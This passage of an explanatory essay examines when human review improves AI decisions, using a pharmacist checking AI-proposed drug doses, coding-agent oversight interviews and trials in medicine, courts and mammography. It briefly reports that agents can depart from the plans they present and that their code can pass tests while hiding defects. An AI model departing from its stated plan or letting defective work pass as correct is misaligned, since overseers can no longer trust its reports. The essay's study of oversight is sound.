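Software developers who use AI agents have to review the agents' actions as well as their text. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise such agents.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately examined its reasoning. A few glanced at its logs or became suspicious when a task took unusually long. Developers tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, which made live monitoring seem less necessary. Some found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

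Developers did most of their checking before the agent started or after it finished. Beforehand, some listed actions the agent must never take, such as deleting certain files, or agreed on a plan with it. Afterwards, they read the changes and ran tests, more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype made only for a demonstration.

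Reviewing an agent's code can take more effort than reviewing one's own. The developers described large volumes of code that they hadn't written and understood only superficially. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix a problem, they had to review the code again because the agent might have altered something else. Developers who write less code may also lose some of the skill they need to review it.

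To cope, they took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But an agent can depart from its plan, and the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had all passed the built-in tests.

In these interviews, developers described their own attention, and the researchers didn't check how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and developers elsewhere may supervise their agents differently. Agents have also become much more capable since the interviews.

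Records of permission requests have the same weakness as the pharmacist's override log. If a developer approves 97 of an agent's 100 requests, the approval rate doesn't show whether any of the 97 was a disaster. The rate also depends on how often the agent asks. If the agent's designer adds 900 requests to read harmless files and the developer approves them all, the rate rises to 99.7%, although the developer is no better or worse at spotting a dangerous command.

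## When review improves on the AI alone, and when it makes things worse

A hospital can't tell from its pharmacist's catch rate alone whether her review makes doses more accurate. She corrects some wrong doses, but she may also change right doses to wrong ones, and when the AI system is accurate, she sees many more right doses than wrong ones.

### The break-even point

Call the AI's error rate e and the pharmacist's correction rate c. The false-correction rate, s, is the share of right doses that she changes to wrong ones. After her review, the remaining errors are those she failed to correct plus those she introduced:

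error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Review lowers the error rate only if she corrects more doses than she spoils, so e × c has to be larger than (1 − e) × s. Dividing both sides by (1 − e) × c gives the break-even condition:

e ÷ (1 − e) > s ÷ c

The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study caught planted errors at a rate of 0.44 and raised false alarms at a rate of 0.10. If the pharmacist does the same, c is 0.44, s is 0.10, and s ÷ c is about 0.227, so her review helps only if the AI is wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases. Her review would cut an AI error rate of 30% to 23.8%, but it would raise an error rate of 5% to 12.3%.

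These values are only illustrative. They come from people scoring teaching videos, and the calculation assumes that every catch leads to a right dose and every false alarm to a wrong one. If a phone call resolves a false alarm, the dose stays right, so a pharmacist's false-correction rate could be far below 10%. A more accurate AI requires a lower rate. If the AI is right 99% of the time and c is still 0.44, review helps only if the pharmacist changes fewer than one in 225 right doses to wrong ones.

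A reviewer who catches most of an AI's errors can still make the results worse. In the earlier example of two hospitals with the same override rate, the pharmacist at Hospital A overrode 8 of 10 wrong doses, but also 12 right ones. If overriding a wrong dose always corrected it and overriding a right dose always made it wrong, her patients ended up with 14 wrong doses instead of 10. At Hospital B, the weaker reviewer corrected 15 of 100 wrong doses and made 5 right ones wrong, so the total fell to 90. Review made the results worse at Hospital A because the AI there made so few errors that the pharmacist's mistaken overrides outnumbered her corrections.

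### When some errors do more harm

Accuracy alone is a poor guide here, as it was for setting the pharmacist's threshold for challenging a dose. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false correction, review reduces total harm when 20 × e × c is larger than (1 − e) × s. The break-even error rate then falls from 18.5% to about 1.1%.

The table counts a false correction as one unit of harm and a missed error as 20, with c and s as before.

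| AI's error rate | Error rate after review | Harm per 1,000 doses, AI alone | Harm per 1,000 doses, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.8% | 6,000 | 3,430 |
| 5% | 12.3% | 1,000 | 655 |
| 1% | 10.5% | 200 | 211 |

At an error rate of 5%, review more than doubles the number of mistakes and still cuts the harm by about a third.

The ratio of 20 has to match what the reviewer does. It may be reasonable if a false correction makes a patient wait an hour for a second blood test. It would be much too high if the pharmacist lowered a correct dose of rivaroxaban, because too little of the drug can lead to a stroke. A hospital could choose a high ratio to justify keeping its reviewers, so it should set the ratio before it sees the results.

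### People, AI and both together

To show whether review improves on the AI alone, an experiment must measure the AI alone, people alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

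The differences below are in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One team in the collection had people sort bird pictures and spot fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. People sorting birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People judging hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Since the AI's error rate was the same, the difference came from how many of its errors people corrected and how many of its correct answers they spoiled. To reach 90%, the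 bird sorters must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while the people judging hotel reviews spoiled more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments predate the language models that hospitals are considering, and they cover tasks that researchers chose because they were easy to study. The results varied widely. On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people used AI.

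### Seventy physicians

In newer trials, reviewers using an AI that outperformed them alone have sometimes come close to matching its performance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2026 trial, Selin Everett and colleagues asked 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases. Some saw a customised GPT-4 system's analysis first, and others gave their own assessment before seeing it. The system then laid out where its view and the physician's agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited the physician to discuss them.

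Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, gives the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both assisted groups clearly beat physicians with conventional resources. The AI alone was not significantly better than either assisted group, so the trial doesn't show that physicians improved the AI's results or made them worse. The AI-first version is closer to a checkpoint. The two-point gap there may mean that physicians introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, or it may be chance.

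The gap was much larger in an earlier trial, where GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and physicians using it had a median of 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The newer system's critiques may have helped physicians see when to change their minds, but the two trials used different tools and participants, so comparing them can't isolate that effect.

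The order of work also affected the AI. When the physician went first, it often repeated the physician's ideas, although the researchers had told it to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. When the physician goes first, a hospital that treats the AI's agreement as confirmation could be counting the physician's opinion twice.

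### Debt cases in Los Angeles

A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

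An assistant built on GPT-4.1 checks each requirement and cites the passage or table in the case file that supports its answer. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without it. The students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who didn't.

Students using the assistant were only slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Averaged over the study's seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students using it. Students with the assistant outperformed the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

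Even so, students reviewing the assistant's work didn't make it worse, although the assistant beat unaided students on every requirement. In the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people usually made the results worse when the AI was better than they were. The assistant was wrong only about 7% of the time, so reviewers who spoiled 10% of its right answers would have lowered its accuracy even if they fixed every mistake. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of its mistakes. If they corrected half of them, the averages imply that they spoiled only about 3% of its right answers.

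The citations probably helped. A student can check a quoted payment date in seconds, but finding it without a citation means searching a file that averages 55 pages. Citations may help less with dosing, because yesterday's creatinine is easy to cite but deciding what it means for today's dose takes judgment.

The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff have on average, and they used the assistant for a single session. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved the worst kind of error, a defect that should have prevented judgment. Unaided students rejected about 8 of these and assisted students about 9, so the study can't show whether the assistant protects people from such errors.

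### The argument for AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla expect AI to stop benefiting from human review. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in JAMA in August 2026, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with it. If both claims are right, a physician who stays involved to correct the AI will probably make care worse.

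*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) argues that two forces will lead physicians to make AI's results worse. The first is algorithm aversion, which is distrusting and overriding algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among experts. The second is deskilling, in which physicians who rely on AI get worse at the task themselves. In the break-even formula, aversion raises s and deskilling lowers c. Automation bias, or trusting the AI too much, also lowers c, so a reviewer can accept the AI's errors and still override its correct decisions.

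In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who overrule it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic supports this, because even a doctor who corrected every mistake would lower accuracy if she wrongly changed more than one in 999 of the AI's correct decisions.

No study in this debate shows an AI that is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary practice. The main comparisons report much more modest results. Two more comparisons come from the Hindustan Times articles *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* and *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

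| Task | AI | Physicians | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 92% | 76%, using GPT-4 | Written cases based on real patients |
| Ranking the correct diagnosis first, o3 | 60% | 15.9%, on a subset | 377 complex written cases |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment, Google's AMIE | 90% | 37% | 159 simulated encounters |
| Diagnosis, MIRA | 87.8% | 78.1% | 311 simulated health records |
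| Emergency diagnosis, o1-preview | 67% | 50% and 55% | Notes from 76 real emergency cases |

The physicians had the AI's help only in the GPT-4 comparison, so the other comparisons can show that AI outperforms physicians, but not that physicians make the AI's results worse. As the HealthBench results also suggest, there is much better evidence that AI outperforms physicians than that physicians make its results worse.

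Emanuel and colleagues base the second claim partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. That finding doesn't mean the physicians made the results worse, although a hospital would still have to pay for review that added nothing. epocrates notes that Emanuel and colleagues dismiss another analysis, of 83 studies, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are even older.

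Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their evidence carefully, but they don't change the arithmetic.

### Cases that arrive complete

The most common objection is that the evidence comes from tidy cases. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors if someone gives it "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may then get in the way. But real patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler that addresses this objection.

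Wachter pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. One read about a patient with the worst headache of their life and told the AI it was a "bad headache". This criticism is fair, though a frightened or confused patient could also leave out something important.

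Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite better evidence from 461 real online visits. An AI system questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and then a physician who could see its recommendation made their own. According to Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physicians' recommendations were worse. This is close to a test of live review, but Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. That study covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and the experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, so a hospital could not have left those patients to the AI alone.

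The emergency cases in the table came from real patients too, but the physicians and the AI worked from notes. allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the AI's advantage depended on how much information was available. In a treatment-planning test from the same research project, the AI scored 89% and physicians 34%. The scoring gave points for 22 possible items and deducted nothing for unnecessary tests, so a long list could beat a focused plan.

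Emanuel accepts that only a few studies have taken place in real clinics. He says autonomous AI is hard to test there because rules on regulation, liability and payment are lacking. That may explain why there are so few studies, but the evidence is still limited. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol thinks the argument "remains unproven".

### What the reviewer knows

A written case also removes much of the reason to have a reviewer. The physician and the AI read the same facts, so the physician can improve on the AI only by reasoning better. In chess, which Emanuel and colleagues use as a precedent, the best programs now beat teams of people and programs, but there too the person and the program can both see the whole board.

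An unsigned comment under Vinay Prasad's post about the JAMA article argues that in studies where AI wins, a human expert has already assembled the case and removed its contradictions, so a physician has nothing left to correct. Real records contain old mistakes that staff copy from note to note. The commenter cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50–82% of their outputs.

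Reviewers miss planted errors too, so this doesn't prove that they would do better. But a pharmacist who can speak to the patient has a source that the AI may lack, and this can change the break-even result. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 doses wrong, 30 of them because the record omits something, such as ibuprofen the patient takes. The pharmacist asks every patient about other medicines and corrects 24 of those 30. She misses the AI's other errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct doses, or about 10. The number of wrong doses still falls from 50 to about 36, even though she corrects fewer than half of the AI's errors.

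She would lose this advantage if the AI could question patients as well as she does. Google's AMIE suggests this may happen. Expert physicians judged it better than doctors at drawing out symptoms and medication histories, though the patients in that study were actors, who knew their own stories and had a reason to cooperate.

### What the five tasks leave out

Other critics accept that AI may do better on cognitive tasks but say medical care involves more than those tasks. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. Wachter compares physicians to doormen. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains that people expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but luxury buildings still employ doormen, who also take in parcels and listen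 to complaints.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a physician in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, might kill people. Prasad, an oncologist who finds their main claim plausible, adds that a patient who needs comfort may not need it from an oncologist.

The critics are right that patients need more than an accurate decision, but that doesn't show that a physician should be able to change each one. A physician could explain a diagnosis and help the patient choose between treatments without overruling the AI's dose calculation. Someone may also need to be accountable for the dose, which is a separate reason to involve a professional. The patient's preferences are harder to separate from the decision. If he would accept a higher risk of stroke to make another bleed less likely, the dose that follows the guidelines may be wrong for him, so a person or a system has to ask him which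 risk he prefers.

Better decisions may not make patients healthier. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, describes a randomised trial of an AI adviser in Kenyan primary care clinics. The AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial tested AI as an aid, so it can't show how AI alone would perform. Similarly, a pharmacist who brings more doses into line with the guidelines may not have prevented any harm. A trial of the rivaroxaban system would need to compare bleeds and strokes in patients whose doses the AI set alone with those in patients whose doses a pharmacist reviewed.

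## How a checkpoint can be made to work

A trial that compared AI dosing with a pharmacist's review would test only one version of that review. A hospital can change which doses the pharmacist reviews, whether she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, and how much practice she gets working without the AI. These choices affect how many errors she corrects and how many she introduces.

### Choosing the cases

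The hospital could send her fewer doses by using a deferral rule, under which the system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. The simplest version defers whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, but this ignores whether the person would do better. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train a model to account for the person's ability. Their method treats "ask the expert" as one more answer the model can give, and trains it on past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's. Ideally, the model then defers when the expert is more likely to be right about that case. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, adds a similar rule to an existing AI system without retraining it. It uses past cases to find the confidence scores at which clinicians do better than the AI.

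Suppose the dosing system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An uncertainty rule sends the pharmacist 200 cases, which contain 35 of the errors. She corrects 70% of the errors she sees and changes 3% of the correct doses to wrong ones. If she had to review all 1,000 cases, her attention would suffer and she would correct only 50% of the errors.

| | AI alone | Pharmacist reviews 200 uncertain cases | Pharmacist reviews all 1,000 |
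|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors she never sees | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| AI errors she sees but doesn't correct | 0 | 10.5 | 25 |
| Right doses she spoils | 0 | 5 | 28.5 |
| **Wrong doses in total** | **50** | **about 30** | **about 54** |

Reviewing every case leaves more wrong doses than reviewing none. Almost the same number of AI errors get through with routing as with full review (25.5 and 25), so routing does better because the reviewer changes fewer right doses to wrong ones. Even if the reviewer could keep correcting 70% of errors across all 1,000 cases, about 44 wrong doses would remain. The 800 cases that routing leaves unreviewed contain only 15 errors, too few to meet the break-even condition.

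If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false correction, the two kinds of review no longer differ much. They result in 515 and 529 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for the AI alone. Routing still saves the pharmacist four-fifths of the work, but reviewing all 1,000 cases would reduce the harm to 329 if she could stay careful throughout.

The 15 errors she never sees are the ones the AI made with high confidence. The proposal to give the 78-year-old 15 mg of rivaroxaban could easily be one of them, because its arithmetic is correct.

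Confidence scores can also be hard to use. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested GPT-4o on sorting 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups with different prompts or output formats. All eight matched human coders on 68–70% of questions. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the set-ups. Part of that range may come from how she extracted the scores, since some set-ups could produce a score before the model reached its final answer. Even so, a hospital that borrowed a threshold from another system could send its pharmacist almost nothing to review, or far more than the pharmacist can read.

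Comparing several AI answers doesn't solve this. On 191 questions, all eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Those questions made up just over half of the mismatches in her main set-up, and a rule that sent answers to people only when the set-ups disagreed would have skipped them all.

A hospital can look for confident errors by sending the pharmacist a random sample of the cases the AI would decide itself. This is slow, because a 5% sample of the 800 cases would contain less than one error on average. The hospital can also send her certain kinds of case however confident the AI is. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, sets an AI's freedom to act according to five features of the action: how much harm it could do, how easily someone could undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an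 independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the inputs. He considers reversibility the most important. On the ward, this could mean letting the AI reschedule a routine blood test but holding every change to a blood thinner for the pharmacist, because a dose can't be taken back once the patient has swallowed it.

Once a case reaches the pharmacist, she still has to find the error in it. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits before payment. Sending reviewers the riskiest cases cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags that pointed to a specific discrepancy. The simulated reviewers were checking caseworkers' decisions rather than an AI's. The saving depends partly on the assumptions that a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one part of a case and corrects its errors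 half the time, but needs five minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80% of the time. The saving held under a wide range of other assumptions, although Chohlas-Wood describes AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven. Flags also can't reveal a job the applicant never disclosed, or ibuprofen a patient never mentioned.

### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested matching human review to risk in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support.

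*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists knew the score from the start, but looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks on suspicious areas, which were available only for scores of 8 to 10.

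*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

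| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the raw count of 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but that difference could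 be due to chance. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

The trial supports giving low-risk cases less human attention, but not removing it, because the protocol required at least one person to read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the AI's marks, since the same women's mammograms got both. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern because AI-supported screening found 68 cancers that had not yet become invasive, compared with 45 under standard reading, and some such cancers never spread.

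MASAI's rule also shares the weakness of the dosing example. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* retrospectively tested the AI version that MASAI used on data from Norway's screening programme. That version gave its top score to 87% of cancers that screening had found, but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had a single reader. But a second reader might have caught few of them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

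A reassuring AI could also make the only reader less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers had a median detection rate, on cancers the AI had missed, of 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. If MASAI's radiologists became less careful in the same way, the AI helped them find enough other cancers to more than make up for it.

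### Answering before the AI does

The pharmacist may judge a dose differently if she works it out from the chart before she sees the AI's proposal, because she then has to decide which lab results matter. If she sees "15 mg" first, she may only check the arithmetic.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The AI's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to defer to it, especially if it came with an explanation.

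Columbia's account gives no figure for how much the order mattered. Deferring to correct advice improves accuracy, so more deference isn't always worse. In the trial with 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged three points more than those who gave their own assessment first. Forming an independent view first should help most when the reviewer has information the AI lacks, and may reduce accuracy when the AI reasons better.

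The same precaution may be worth taking with advice from colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. This supports Zwaan and colleagues' objection to treating automation bias as a special problem. In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the two readings were not fully independent. ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, kept the AI's result from the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score sent the examination to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had found it suspicious.

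A pharmacist who works out every dose before seeing the AI's answer saves no time by using the AI. At three minutes each, 1,000 doses would take 50 hours. The 200 uncertain cases would take 10 hours, so sending only those to the pharmacist for independent judgment could make it practical where it is most useful.

### A traffic light on the recommendation

Another option is to show the AI's answer with a warning about how far to trust it. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of AI-trained physicians. They asked 72 physicians to assess six fictional patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating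 and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores given by three language models from different families.

Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different comparisons, so these results don't establish that the lights recovered half the loss.

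The researchers call this a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. But the traffic light also gave the physicians new information from the output of three other models. They may have checked the doubtful recommendations more carefully, or just trusted three models over one. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which helped. Still, a warning tied to a particular recommendation may be easier to act on than the explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where clinicians had to work out that the model was biased.

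The lights could do harm if all the models make the same mistake, because the mistake would then get a green light. Ghanem cites a study of AI-written code in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Taking a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A dosing system with lights would need to count wrong doses that got a green light separately, since the pharmacist is most likely to approve those.

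### Planting errors during ordinary work

Airport security can measure screeners' attention on the job with software called threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the threat was fictional, whether or not she spotted it. Managers can calculate her catch rate, and she sees threats often enough to keep expecting them.

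Researchers have planted errors in AI-drafted messages, code and diagnoses, but only in short experiments, not in people's regular jobs. Ghanem proposes routinely planting errors for people who review AI systems' work in software security, and measuring over time what share of them each reviewer catches. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The nearest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed more silent defects after getting feedback. That experiment can't show whether planted errors would keep a reviewer alert for months.

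The model of the pharmacist's threshold for challenging a dose suggests why planted errors might help reviewers catch real ones. When 10 of 1,000 doses are wrong, the threshold that minimises her total mistakes is 3.3, and she misses about 90% of the wrong doses, so she catches about one. If the hospital plants another 40 wrong doses, 5% of the doses she sees are wrong and the best threshold falls to about 2.5. She then misses 68%, so she catches about three of the ten real errors but raises about six more false alarms. This assumes that she adjusts to the error rate she sees and can't tell planted errors from real ones.

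Hospitals that plant wrong doses to test pharmacists would need a safeguard that airports don't. If a pharmacist approves a planted dose, the software must cancel it before it reaches a nurse, and a fault in that step could poison a patient. Hospitals would also need time to collect enough results to measure each pharmacist's catch rate precisely. If a pharmacist catches 28 of 40 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

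Planted errors also have to resemble the AI's errors. Suppose half the charts are easy and half are hard. The AI errs on 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, and the pharmacist misses 10% of errors on easy charts and 50% on hard ones. If the hospital spreads planted errors evenly over all the charts, she misses 30% of them. But she misses 46% of the AI's errors, because nine-tenths of them are on hard charts. Ghanem uses the ratio of these two miss rates, here about 1.5, to measure how much the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same charts. A ratio of 1 would mean they fail independently. He recommends calculating it separately for each type of fault, and again whenever the developer updates the model.

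### Keeping the reviewer's skill

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from AI in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas on the screen during colonoscopies. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

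Before using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After a period of using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The review calls this an early signal because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI. The patients in the second period may have been different, or the doctors may have used the software for patients more likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer to find in the unassisted procedures. Seasonal changes could also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts, and the study didn't establish whether the doctors had become less skilled or had, for example, paid less attention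 when the software was off.

Even if the software caused the whole decline, patients could still be better off overall. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, by about 9 percentage points in one and 14 in the other. If the software raises that share by 9 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, doctors find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they use it in over 40% of procedures. But a checkpoint depends on what the reviewer can do without the AI. A pharmacist whose skill had declined by a fifth might still produce good doses with the system's help but be much worse at noticing when the system was wrong.

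Ghanem recommends scheduled practice without AI. The hospital could hide the system's proposal in one case out of 20, have the pharmacist work out the dose, and compare the two answers. Each of these cases would give her practice and show the hospital whether her dose differs from the system's, though someone would have to establish which was right. To learn whether practice preserves skill, a hospital group could assign it at random to half of its pharmacists and test all of them without AI a year later.

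### What to measure

Ghanem argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing it. That is a fair inference over thousands of cases. But if the AI errs 1% of the time, a batch of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a careful reviewer would then have nothing to override.

The table below adapts Ghanem's conditions for effective oversight to the dosing system and adds rows for routing and the overall result. None of these indicators has an established pass mark, so a hospital would have to set its own before collecting data.

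| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when the pharmacist works without AI | It falls from one test to the next |
| Information | Share of cases in which she opened the evidence she needed, such as earlier creatinine results | She approves doses from the summary screen alone |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time a careful check takes | She has 96 seconds for a three-minute check |
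| Authority | How often managers or senior doctors reverse her refusals, and whether they were right | They overrule her on doses that later prove wrong |
| A way to stop the action | Time from refusal to cancelled order, measured in drills | A nurse could give the dose before the order changes |
| Independent judgment | Share of cases in which she records a dose before seeing the AI's, and how often the two differ | She almost always changes her answer to match the AI's |
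| Vigilance | Catch rate and false-alarm rate on planted errors in her normal queue | She catches far fewer than in a scheduled test |
| Routing | Error rate in a random sample of the cases the AI decides itself | Serious errors turn up among the AI's confident decisions |
| Overall benefit | Wrong doses, weighted by harm, before and after her review of the same cases | Review leaves as much harm as the AI alone |

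## Who answers for the decision, and what role professionals should have

If those measurements showed that the pharmacist's review didn't reduce harm, the hospital might still want her to approve each dose so that somebody answers for it. If the 78-year-old has a bleed, his family can ask her why she approved 15 mg of rivaroxaban, complain to her licensing board, or sue.

### The case for a signature

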